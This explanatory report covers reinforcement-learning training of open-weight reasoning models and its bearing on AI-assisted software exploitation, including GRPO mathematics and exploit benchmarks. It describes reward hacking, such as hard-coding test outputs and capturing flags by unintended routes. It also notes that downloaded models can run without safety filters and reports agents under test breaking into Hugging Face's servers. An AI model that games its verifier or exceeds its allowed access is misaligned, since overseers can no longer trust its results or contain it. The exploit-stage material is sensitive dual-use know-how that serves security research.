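# Reinforcement learning for reasoning in open-weight models, and what it means for cyber offence

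## Reasoning models, open weights and the stages of a cyberattack

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to work through a problem at length before answering. Developers usually do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Since early 2025, several companies have released strong reasoning models that anyone can download. These models write software well, and that skill is closely related to the skill of finding the faults that let an intruder in. For security, this raises the questions of how much reinforcement learning adds to a model's ability to attack computers, and what changes when anyone can have a copy of the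 model.

### Training on answers that a program can check

Developers train a model in two broad phases, pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, they adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next token in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal about mathematics, programming languages and much else, but it does not reliably follow instructions or finish tasks. Post-training covers all later training, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers; this is called distillation when another model wrote the examples. Reinforcement learning requires only tasks and a way to score the model's attempts, so it can work without example answers.

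Before answering, reasoning models write out intermediate steps as ordinary text, called a chain of thought. Researchers first obtained these steps by asking for them in the prompt, with a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". Writing out the steps helps because each new token depends on the tokens before it, so later steps can use earlier partial results.

A model in training might be given this arithmetic problem: "A school orders 14 boxes of 36 pencils and sends back 29 damaged ones. How many does it keep?" The model makes several complete attempts, known as rollouts. One multiplies 14 by 36 to get 504, subtracts 29 and answers 475. Another makes a multiplication error and answers 465, and a third adds the 29 and answers 533. A short program compares each final number with the stored answer, 475, and gives the first attempt a reward of 1 and the other two a reward of 0. The training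 algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the steps of the first attempt more probable and those of the others less probable. These changes accumulate over many thousands of problems. Nobody has to write out a solution, because the program checks only the final answer. An attempt that reached 475 through two errors that cancelled out would therefore earn the same reward.

A programming task works the same way, with unit tests in place of the stored answer. Unit tests are small programs that call a piece of code with known inputs and check that the outputs are correct. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list, and the tests require 2 for the list 3, 1, 2 and 2.5 for the list 4, 1, 3, 2. A function that doesn't sort the list fails the first test, and one that sorts but doesn't handle lists of even length fails the second. A correct function passes both and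 earns the reward, but so does a function that computes no median and just returns 2 for the first list and 2.5 for the second. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task that the reward was meant to measure, and it recurs wherever people train or test models against an automatic check.

Rewards of this type are called verifiable rewards, the checking program is the verifier, and the method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a version very close to the two examples. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed format that a simple rule could check. For competition programming, software ran the model's code on prepared test cases. The model earned a second reward for keeping its reasoning in a marked-off part of the output. DeepSeek-AI did not otherwise constrain the reasoning. It also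 did not use a second neural network as a judge on these tasks, because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges during large-scale training.

Longer tasks need more than a single answer. An agent is a model that acts, observes the effect and adjusts, for example by running a command, reading the error message and trying again. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic model as a language model plus a harness, the code around it that builds its prompts, calls its tools and keeps track of its progress. An agent's test score therefore measures the model and harness together.

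### What publishing the weights allows and what it rules out

A closed model runs on its developer's servers, and users reach it only through an interface the developer controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights as a file. The model card *GLM-5.3* (Z.ai, 2026) describes one such model, from a Chinese developer, with 753 billion parameters. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts the card and recorded 410,074 downloads of the model in a month. It also listed 37 compressed versions and three that other people had trained further. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source, because the developer can publish the weights without the code behind them.

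Anyone with the weights file can run the model privately, without sending requests to an outside service. They can also alter it and train it further on whatever they like, including any task for which they can write a verifier. Its size is a practical limit, because at one byte per parameter, 753 billion parameters take up about 750 gigabytes of memory, which requires a rented or purchased server rather than a laptop. Firms and criminal groups of modest means can still afford one, and the compressed versions need less memory.

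Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot recall other people's copies, see what they do with the model, or ban them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* contrasts this with Anthropic, which discovered misuse of its closed model Claude related to biological weapons and banned the accounts responsible. The developer also loses the filters it runs on its own servers, and people who run a downloaded model don't have to install any. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such filters by switching OpenAI's default ones back on for GPT-5.5, a closed model, and asking it to write exploits. The filters stopped 88.2% of the attempts before the model had run a single command, and the rest never got beyond initial exploration.

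The same filters can hinder defenders. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face turned to open-weight models for its investigation because, according to CBS News, the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack.

### One skill, two users

In security, a tool or skill is called dual-use if it helps both defenders and attackers. Suppose a model reads the source code of a library that opens image files, and produces a small image that makes the library crash. For the library's maintainer, this file is close to an ideal bug report, because it proves that the fault exists, shows where it is, and can later confirm that the fix works. For an attacker, the same file is a first step towards an image that takes over the phone of whoever opens it. The maintainer then has to write a patch and get people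 to install it, and the attacker has until they install it to turn the crash into a working attack.

BountyBench, built by Stanford AI Lab, has separate tasks for detecting, exploiting and patching flaws. It covers 25 software systems and 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Even exploitation has a defensive use, because a security team with hundreds of open bug reports needs to know which flaws an attacker could actually exploit. A higher score on a benchmark of offensive skill therefore doesn't show whether attackers or defenders will benefit.

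### From a flaw to an attack

*Finding a flaw.* An attack on software starts from an unfixed flaw. Many serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program written in C or C++ writes past the end of the memory it has reserved or uses memory it has already released. The established way to find them automatically is fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and watches for a crash. A flaw unknown to the maintainer is called a zero-day. Once a patch exists, the flaw is called an N-day, and it remains dangerous on every machine that has not been updated.

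*Reproducing the flaw.* Reports often describe a flaw without supplying an input that triggers it, so someone must construct one, called a proof of concept. This is the main task in *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,507 past flaws from 188 software projects, nearly all of them well-known open-source programs that Google's fuzzing service had tested. The agent receives the source code from before the repair and a short description of the flaw. It succeeds if its input crashes the unrepaired program but not the repaired one, which ties the crash to that flaw. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that human experts need about five hours for comparable work.

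CyberGym covers only memory faults that produce a detectable crash, so its scores are weak evidence of how well a model handles other flaws, such as those in a website's login logic. The standard task also gives the agent a description of the flaw, often with its rough location, although Z.ai's card presents its CyberGym result as one for "vulnerability discovery". Only the hardest setting, Level 0, withholds the description. In that setting, CyberGym's agents found new flaws in current software, which the researchers reported to the maintainers. The project as a whole found 34 zero-days. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a successor from much the same group, tests discovery, proof of concept and repair together on 920 flaws in 139 projects.

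Scores on CyberGym, the older benchmark, are meanwhile approaching the maximum. In Wang and colleagues' own evaluation, the best result was 22.0%, from OpenAI's GPT-5 with extended reasoning; without it, the same model scored 7.7%. The eight models in Z.ai's comparison of August 2026 all scored between 77.2% and 84.5%, so a one-point lead now means very little.

*Turning it into an exploit.* A crash stops a program, whereas an exploit makes it do something its owner did not permit. Getting from a crash to an exploit takes a lot of work. An attacker usually has to build primitives, which are small, reliable capabilities such as reading or overwriting a chosen location in memory, and then use them to take control of which instructions the program executes. Modern software makes this harder by placing code and data at random addresses and confining risky components to a sandbox, a walled-off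 region of memory.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far up this ladder a model climbs. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Edge and many other programs, with the normal defences on. The agent gets 300 turns and the patch, which shows it where the fault was. A program checks for 16 capabilities in five tiers: reaching the faulty code, triggering the fault, gaining primitives inside the sandbox, gaining them outside it, and running code of the attacker's choice. The checks change secret values from round to round, so a submission cannot pass by repeating a memorised address. In the main runs, 429 submissions contained a fixed address, and none of them received credit for it.

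ExploitBench awards partial credit, and developers quote the average share of its 16 capabilities that a model reaches. Nine of the 16 lie at or below the sandbox wall, so a model that reached the wall on every flaw but never crossed it would score 56%. Readers therefore cannot tell from Z.ai's figure of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 how many of the 41 flaws the model exploited fully. The number of completed exploits is more informative. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was not on general release at the time, completed 18. Among the eight models then available to the public, GPT-5.5 completed one, and only in OpenAI's own harness.

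The harness affects the lower tiers as well. When Lee and Brumley's harness sent reminders mid-run, GPT-5.5 gained primitives inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8. The benchmark also covers only one program and excludes two things a working attacker would care about: a payload that does real damage undetected, and reliability on machines that differ from the test machine.

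ExploitGym is broader and less fine-grained. It has 898 flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw, but normally without the patch. It has two hours to run unauthorised code and use it to read a secret value, the flag, that it could not otherwise reach. A second model then reviews the record of the attempt to confirm that the agent used the intended flaw. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 of them through the flaw it had been given. The headline figure counts the other 90 as failures, although they would still concern a defender.

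The main ExploitGym results come from runs with standard defences switched off. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with defences on, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. On V8 alone, GPT-5.5 fell from 27 to 3, which is consistent with its poor results at the top of ExploitBench. Some of the 898 flaws may not be exploitable, so the highest achievable score is unknown. The benchmark includes nothing from Windows, iOS or Android. Later scores often refer to 869 tasks because the first packaged release contained that many, according to the newsletter writer kenhuangus.

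Both exploit benchmarks could also serve as training material, since each pairs a task with an automatic check. Lee and Brumley discuss this use and argue that a deterministic grader is a better source of reward than a model acting as judge. They have some stake in this because Brumley also works for the security company Bugcrowd, which builds reinforcement-learning environments that teach models to find, exploit and patch flaws.

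*Joining exploits.* A single exploit rarely gives an attacker everything they need. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that code execution inside V8 gives control of a single browser tab. To reach the rest of the computer, an attacker typically needs a second flaw to escape the browser's outer sandbox, and perhaps a third in the operating system. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, were most concerned about Mythos Preview's ability to combine such pieces into a complete chain. Neither ExploitBench nor ExploitGym includes a task that requires separate flaws in separate programs, so evidence on this stage has to come from elsewhere.

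*Running an attack across a network.* An intruder who controls one machine still has to learn what else is connected, collect passwords, move from computer to computer and reach something of value without setting off an alarm. This depends more on knowing how organisations configure their systems than on detailed reasoning about memory. An intruder can also skip the earlier stages by using a stolen password instead of an exploit. Lee and Brumley cite one evaluation, Incalmo, in which attack systems built on Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could not complete attacks across several machines, but those models date from 2025 and newer ones are far more capable. Testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, now measure this stage on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that allow an attack of many steps.

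### From o1 to the open-weight models of 2026

The current period began in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a closed model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. OpenAI showed users only a summary of the model's chain of thought. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the weights of DeepSeek-R1 and an account of its training, including a trial run in which reinforcement learning alone raised a base model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek also released several smaller models distilled from R1. Other developers could now use the published method and weights to build their own reasoning models.

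Chinese developers have led much of the progress in open-weight models in 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and, according to SemiAnalysis, without regional limits. Moonshot followed with Kimi K3, which the company says trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but matches them in some areas. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, built by further post-training on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and held back the weights for two weeks of security checks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

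Which open-weight model leads in early October 2026 depends on the benchmark. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, claims that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, released in September, narrowly beats GLM-5.3 on a general capability index. Z.ai's own table shows Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.3 on a test of tool use, 76.5 to 73.0, but it also shows GLM-5.3 ahead of both Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro on CyberGym and, by a wide margin, on ExploitBench.

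## Theory: what the reward changes in the model

GLM-5.3 shares its base model with GLM-5.2, so its gains come from post-training. How much a developer can gain this way depends on how the reward changes the weights. The basic mathematics is short and explains some of the method's failures as well as its successes.

### One training step

Reinforcement-learning researchers use the word policy for the rule by which a system chooses its actions. For a language model, the policy is a set of probabilities. Given a task x, the model produces each possible answer y with some probability π(y | x), which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The verifier then gives the answer a reward r(x, y), here 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Training aims to maximise the average reward:

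J = E[ r(x, y) ]

E means an average over training tasks and the model's own answers. When rewards are either 0 or 1, J is the model's success rate.

To maximise J, the trainer has to know how a small change to the weights would affect it. The verifier can't supply this, because it returns only a pass or a fail. But the weights affect J only through the probabilities of the answers, and the trainer can calculate how those respond. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, derive the resulting formula, the policy gradient, which dates from 1992:

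∇J = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

The last term is the direction in which to move the weights to make answer y more likely. In practice, the trainer samples some answers, checks them, and adjusts the weights to make the ones that passed more likely.

Used directly, this formula ignores failures, and its estimates vary a lot from batch to batch. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the reward the model usually gets on that task. The subtraction leaves the average direction unchanged but makes the estimate steadier. Reward minus baseline is the advantage, which is positive for an attempt that did better than usual and negative for one that did worse. Earlier methods took the baseline from a critic, a second neural network of about the same size as the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no critic. It samples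 a group of attempts at the same task and compares them with each other:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming task, and two pass the tests. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433. Each successful attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failed one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the two successes more likely and the six failures less likely, with each success weighted three times as heavily as each failure. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact values depend on a convention. Some software divides by seven instead of eight when it calculates the standard deviation, which gives +1.62 and −0.54.

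GRPO also limits how much the model can change. For each token, it compares the current probability with the probability when the attempt was sampled. Once a token in a successful attempt has become, say, 20% more likely, that attempt stops raising its probability, and a similar limit applies to tokens in failed attempts. A separate penalty, the KL term, grows as the model drifts from a reference copy, usually the model at the start of training. The original GRPO run sampled 64 attempts per question and made one update per batch. Unlike the later DeepSeek-R1, it scored the attempts with a learned reward model.

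Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. If a successful attempt spends fifty lines on a wrong idea before recovering, the update makes the wrong idea more likely too. This tends to average out over many attempts, because wrong ideas turn up more often in failures, but in a long attempt the reward carries little information about any single step. *DeepSeekMath* reports better results from scoring each reasoning step separately. But that requires a second model to judge the steps, which loses the main benefit of checking answers with a program.

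### Why the starting model matters

If all eight attempts had failed, every reward would equal the group mean, every advantage would be zero, and the reward would teach the model nothing. The same is true if all eight succeed. When one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

For a group of 16, this comes to under 2% when p is 0.001, about 15% when p is 0.01, and about 97% when p is 0.2. A developer who trains a weak model on hard tasks therefore spends most of the computation on groups that produce no learning. Increasing the group size to 64 raises the figure for p = 0.01 to 47%, but each group then takes four times as much computation.

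Dividing by the standard deviation partly makes up for the rarity of success. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that the advantage of a successful attempt is √((1 − p)/p), where p is the share of attempts that succeed, so a single success among 16 attempts receives +3.87. But according to the survey by Wang and colleagues, the developers of the open model OLMo 3 left out the division because it gives extra weight to questions that are much too hard or much too easy.

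Even with the division, a model that starts with a low success rate improves slowly. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a simplified equation for GRPO in which the success rate, p, changes at a speed proportional to (p(1 − p))^1.5. By that formula, a model that succeeds 1% of the time improves more than a hundred times more slowly than one that succeeds half the time. Improvement speeds up as the success rate rises towards one half, so a capability can seem to appear suddenly after a long stretch in which training had little visible effect.

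Developers have several ways around the problem. Many discard the uniform groups, which saves computation on the update but doesn't produce a success on tasks where every attempt failed. Others first train the model on worked examples so that it succeeds occasionally. Hybrid Post-Training, one method in the survey, uses reinforcement learning on tasks where enough of a group's attempts succeed and imitation of a worked solution on the rest. Another, Absolute Zero, has the model invent its own programming tasks and rewards it for inventing tasks it can solve only some of the time.

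This dependence on the starting model makes open weights important for security. Someone who wants to train a model to exploit software needs one that already succeeds occasionally. Most groups cannot pre-train such a model, but they can download one. A stronger open-weight release therefore gives users both its existing abilities and a starting point from which further training can work on harder tasks.

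### New solutions, or old ones more often

A model that scores 1% on a set of problems may solve one problem in a hundred every time, or it may solve every problem once in a hundred attempts. Repeated sampling tells these cases apart. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.01, pass@1 is 1%, pass@100 is 63% and pass@500 is above 99%. Researchers then average pass@k over all the problems in a benchmark.

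Pass@k is the main tool in a dispute over what reinforcement learning does. One view is that training raises the probability of solutions that the base model could already produce, which *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) calls sharpening. The other view, called discovery, is that training finds solutions that the base model would not have produced however many times it was sampled. If training only sharpens, the trained model should lead at k = 1 and the base model should catch up as k grows. If training also discovers new solutions, some of the trained model's lead should persist.

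The base model can even overtake the trained one. Imagine a benchmark of two problems. The base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. The average scores would be:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 51% |
| 256 | over 99% | 61% |

The trained model is clearly the better choice for someone who takes the first answer, but the base model is better for someone who can make 256 attempts and tell which one worked.

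*The case for sharpening.* The policy gradient uses only answers that the model has sampled, so a solution it never samples earns no reward. Mroueh proves a precise version of this for an idealised GRPO. In his formula, training multiplies the reference model's probability of every correct answer by one factor and of every incorrect answer by a smaller one, then rescales the results. Training therefore raises the success rate on a task above the starting model's, unless the starting rate is zero, in which case it stays at zero. *DeepSeekMath* had suggested the same reading after finding in experiments that reinforcement learning improved the model's majority answer but not its pass@k.

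A starting rate of exactly zero hardly ever occurs, though. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model normally gives every finite answer some positive probability, however tiny. But a solution with a chance of one in a million has less than a 1% chance of turning up in 8,192 attempts, so a user would probably never see it. If training raised its chance to one in ten, a theorist could still call that sharpening, but a user would reasonably say that the model had learned to do something new. Wu and colleagues therefore define a model's reach for a fixed number of attempts, and count the problems it gains and loses in training at that number.

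*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) makes the stronger claim that whenever reinforcement learning raises pass@1, it must make the model worse at some problems. The paper assumes that a language model has a fixed list of strategies, such as "try small cases" or "work backwards", which it applies across many problems. Training shifts probability towards the strategies with the highest average success rates. If each strategy is the only one that solves certain problems, raising the probability of one lowers the chance of solving problems that depend on another. If, in addition, the hardest problems depend on strategies with below-average success, the base model must have a higher pass@k than the trained one when k is large.

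The proof depends heavily on its assumptions. Liu gives a counterexample with two specialised strategies and one general strategy that is nearly as good as each specialist on its own problem and much better on a third. Moving all the probability to the general strategy does not lower the success rate on any problem and raises the average by 17 percentage points. Careful reading of code and systematic debugging look more like general strategies than narrow tricks, so the trade-off may be mild in programming and security. A more basic limitation is that the proof assumes a fixed list of strategies whose success rates never change. Under these assumptions, training cannot add a strategy or improve how well one is carried out, so the conclusion that reinforcement learning cannot widen a model's reach follows largely from the assumptions themselves.

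The best theoretical argument for discovery is that skills combine. Suppose a solution needs three separate steps, and the base model gets each one right 1% of the time. The whole solution then succeeds one time in a million, so training on that task alone would almost never start. But if easier tasks reward each step separately, and training on them raises each step's success rate to 50%, the full solution succeeds 12.5% of the time. Every update was sharpening, yet the model can now solve a task it effectively could not solve before. This works only if a step learned on one task carries over to others, a possibility left out of theories that treat each task on its own.

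Training on failures may help as well. When an update makes a wrong answer less likely, other answers become more likely, including some the model has rarely tried. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* reports that training on failed attempts alone produced more new sequences of words than training on successful ones. New wording is weak evidence of a new solution, because a model can phrase the same bad idea in many ways.

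Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k is a flawed measure because it credits a correct answer even if the reasoning behind it was wrong. In a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 1,024 random guesses at a problem would include the correct answer about 64% of the time. A base model that catches up at large k may therefore do so by luck. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts a correct answer only if a judge also finds its chain of thought correct.

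They also prove that rewarding answers alone can improve reasoning, provided sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than flawed reasoning. Suppose 20% of attempts use sound reasoning, and these reach the right answer 90% of the time, compared with 10% for flawed attempts. The average advantage is then +1.46 for sound attempts and −0.36 for flawed ones. The theorem concerns only how the share of sound attempts changes, which is compatible with sharpening, so it doesn't show that the reasoning is new. But it does weaken the pass@k evidence against discovery, at least on tasks where a model can guess the answer. Guessing is much less of a concern for exploits, because a model has almost no chance of guessing a long random secret in a thousand tries.

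The theory allows for more discovery than the strongest sharpening claims do. It shows that reinforcement learning needs some success to build on, but it sets no limit on how far a developer can get by moving from easier tasks to harder ones. Researchers have used controlled experiments to try to find out how often this happens in practice.

Reinforcement learning matters more to an attacker when failed attempts have consequences. Someone looking for an input that crashes a program can run a copy on their own machine, make 500 attempts, and see which ones crash it. A base model that succeeds 1% of the time is nearly sufficient for this, and reinforcement learning mostly saves money. Inside someone else's network, a failed attempt may raise an alarm or crash the machine the intruder was relying on. The success rate of a single attempt matters far more there, and nobody disputes that reinforcement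 learning raises it.

### Small gains over a long task

Higher reliability per step matters more when a task has many steps. If a task requires all n steps to succeed, and each does so independently with probability q, the task succeeds with probability q^n. With 32 steps, that is 3% at q = 0.9 and 52% at q = 0.98. An improvement of eight percentage points per step, which might look modest on a test of single steps, makes the full task about fifteen times more likely to succeed.

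Pure sharpening could therefore change what a model can do in an attack even if it taught the model no new technique. Breaking into a network involves many ordinary actions, such as reading a configuration file, choosing the right account or noticing that a command has failed. If an attack takes 35 such actions and any failure ends it, a model that gets each one right 90% of the time will rarely finish, while one that gets each right 98% of the time will finish about half the time. A test of individual techniques would show that both models can do everything required.

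The success rate on a real task may be higher or lower than this calculation gives, because the steps aren't independent. Agents can often notice a mistake and try again. If a model with q = 0.9 can detect each failure and retry once, its effective rate per step is 0.99 and it completes the 32 steps 72% of the time. Recovering from mistakes can therefore matter as much as accuracy, and training on complete tasks can reward it.

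Errors also tend to occur together in the same task. A model that misunderstands how a network is laid out, for example, may get every later step wrong. In the extreme case, a model that gets every step right on 90% of tasks and every step wrong on the rest has an average per-step success rate of 90%. It also finishes 90% of tasks, far more than the 3% that the formula gives.

A single hard step has the opposite effect. If 31 steps always succeed and the last succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the average rate per step is about 0.97, which would give a completion rate of more than a third, but the true rate is 1%. An attack that needs one difficult exploit among many routine actions is roughly like this, so making the routine actions more reliable would hardly help. The formula is best used to explain why small gains can have large effects. Forecasting any particular attack would require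 measurements of complete attempts.

### Why code and security suit this training

Each training step needs many scored attempts, so the verifier has to be accurate and use little compute. Program checks meet both needs, since they return the same score every time and use almost no compute, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes. Developers can also produce new programming tasks in bulk by taking past bugs from public projects and using each project's own tests to check whether the model has fixed them.

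Offensive security has checks that are at least as clear, such as the crashes in CyberGym and the secret values in ExploitGym. The targets are software, so a developer can run thousands of isolated copies at once and throw away the ones the model breaks. When a benchmark awards partial credit, as ExploitBench does, a group of attempts that all fall short of a full exploit can still receive different scores, so the model can learn from them before it has ever succeeded completely.

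Some defensive work is harder to score than writing exploits. One working exploit proves that a flaw is exploitable, but no finite set of tests proves that a patch has closed every route to the flaw without breaking something else in the program. A verifier for patches will therefore accept some bad ones. This may give offence some advantage in training, but the advantage is easy to overstate, because defenders need to find and reproduce flaws as much as attackers do, and those tasks have equally clear checks.

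Other parts of an attack are also hard to check. Staying unnoticed for weeks, judging which documents are valuable and deceiving an employee all depend on people and organisations, which simulations reproduce poorly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, says more generally that verifiable rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality. Reinforcement learning will therefore probably improve exploit writing faster than it improves a model's ability to carry out a whole intrusion.

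### When the verifier is wrong

Even unit tests miss cases, and they sometimes reject a correct program because it runs too slowly or formats its output differently. Rad and colleagues analyse what happens when these errors are random. In their theoretical model, the direction of learning depends on the share of correct attempts that the verifier accepts minus the share of incorrect attempts that it accepts. If a verifier accepts 90% of correct attempts and 30% of incorrect ones, the difference is +0.6, and training is slower than with a perfect verifier but eventually reaches the same accuracy. If the difference is zero, the language model drifts without learning, and if it is negative, the language model gets steadily worse.

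An experiment tested this theory by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards. As predicted, accuracy rose when the verifier was more likely to accept correct work than incorrect work, and fell when the reverse was true. This is reassuring for developers because few verifiers are more likely to accept incorrect work.

Reward hacking is more dangerous because the errors aren't random. Suppose that 20% of a model's attempts are correct programs, 79% are ordinary failures, and 1% are hard-coded to return the outputs that the tests expect. The tests accept 90% of the correct programs, none of the ordinary failures and all of the hard-coded programs. By Rad and colleagues' measure, this verifier starts out excellent, at +0.89, because it accepts only about 1% of incorrect attempts. But a hard-coded program receives an average reward of 1.0 and a correct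 one only 0.9, so with enough training, hard-coded programs replace correct ones. As the ordinary failures disappear, hard-coded programs make up more of the incorrect attempts, and the measure falls towards −0.1 even though the tests haven't changed. A developer who checked the verifier only on the untrained model's attempts would have had little warning of this.

The theorem of Wen and colleagues doesn't apply to the same example, because it requires sound work to earn the reward more often than unsound work. Even a small flaw in the tests can cause this problem if it allows one shortcut that earns the reward more reliably than doing the task, and the model tries that shortcut often enough to be rewarded for it.

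Security tasks are especially prone to this, because the training rewards finding unintended ways through software, and the verifier is itself software. An agent that reads the secret from a badly configured test machine earns the same reward as one that exploits the intended flaw. GPT-5.5 did a milder version of this in ExploitGym, where it captured some flags without using the intended flaw. Such cases only distort the score in a test, but in training each one would make the model more likely to bypass the intended flaw again.

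The KL penalty offers some protection against reward hacking because it keeps the model close to a starting point where hacks were rare. Mroueh cites earlier work in which reward hacking appeared even with verifiable rewards once the penalty was weak. But the survey by Wang and colleagues describes several recent training methods, including those for OLMo 3 and Mistral's Magistral, that drop the penalty so that the model can change more freely. Developers who drop it have to rely on the quality of their verifiers and on reading what the model does. Xiaomi's account of training MiMo-V2.6 includes cases of reward hacking.

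## Controlled experiments: new ability or more reliable use of old ability

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning can teach reasoning comes from a single training run. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning alone to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each training step used 32 questions, mostly in mathematics, programming and logic, and 16 attempts at each. The run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts.

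DeepSeek-AI tracked the model's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students. The model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the final figure to 86.7%.

The answers also grew to thousands of tokens, although the model was not rewarded for length. They contained more checking and more alternative approaches, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. When DeepSeek-AI doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 steps, both accuracy and answer length jumped.

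R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek-AI built DeepSeek-R1 from the same base model in four stages. After fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples, the model scored 59.0% on the AIME mathematics contest, well below R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks raised the score to 74.0%, and a second round of fine-tuning raised it to 78.1%. A final round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness, brought it to 79.8%, only about two points above R1-Zero.

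R1-Zero's higher score is consistent with both sharpening and discovery, because it measures only single attempts. DeepSeek-AI credits much of the result to pre-training. The base model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek-AI says this training lets the base model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning then picks out the good ones.

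### Giving the base model more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the missing comparison on smaller models. They gave base models and their trained versions the same problems, with up to 1,024 attempts at each. Most of the models were from Qwen2.5, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts.

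In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Test problems, 1 attempt | Test problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the success rate of a single attempt on the test problems. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the final model solved about 43 fewer of the 821 problems than the base model. Five other training algorithms gave similar results to GRPO, so the choice of algorithm doesn't explain the pattern.

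Some of the narrowing may come from training repeatedly on the same 2,000 problems. Most of the improvement on test problems came in the first 150 steps, but almost all of the loss at 256 attempts came later. After step 150, accuracy on the training problems rose by another 16 points, while single-attempt accuracy on the test problems rose by only three. At 128 questions per step, 450 steps would cover the training problems about 29 times, whereas R1-Zero went through its data 1.6 times.

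Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model could solve. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Similarly, in a published sample of about 50 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had missed. Lucky guesses can't explain the programming result, because a guess almost never passes a full set of unit tests.

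A further check measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's answers. They were about as likely as the base model's own most typical answers, as expected under sharpening. But this check used only two problems and 16 answers to each, so it adds little to the evidence from the counts of solved problems.

### Training for longer and checking the reasoning

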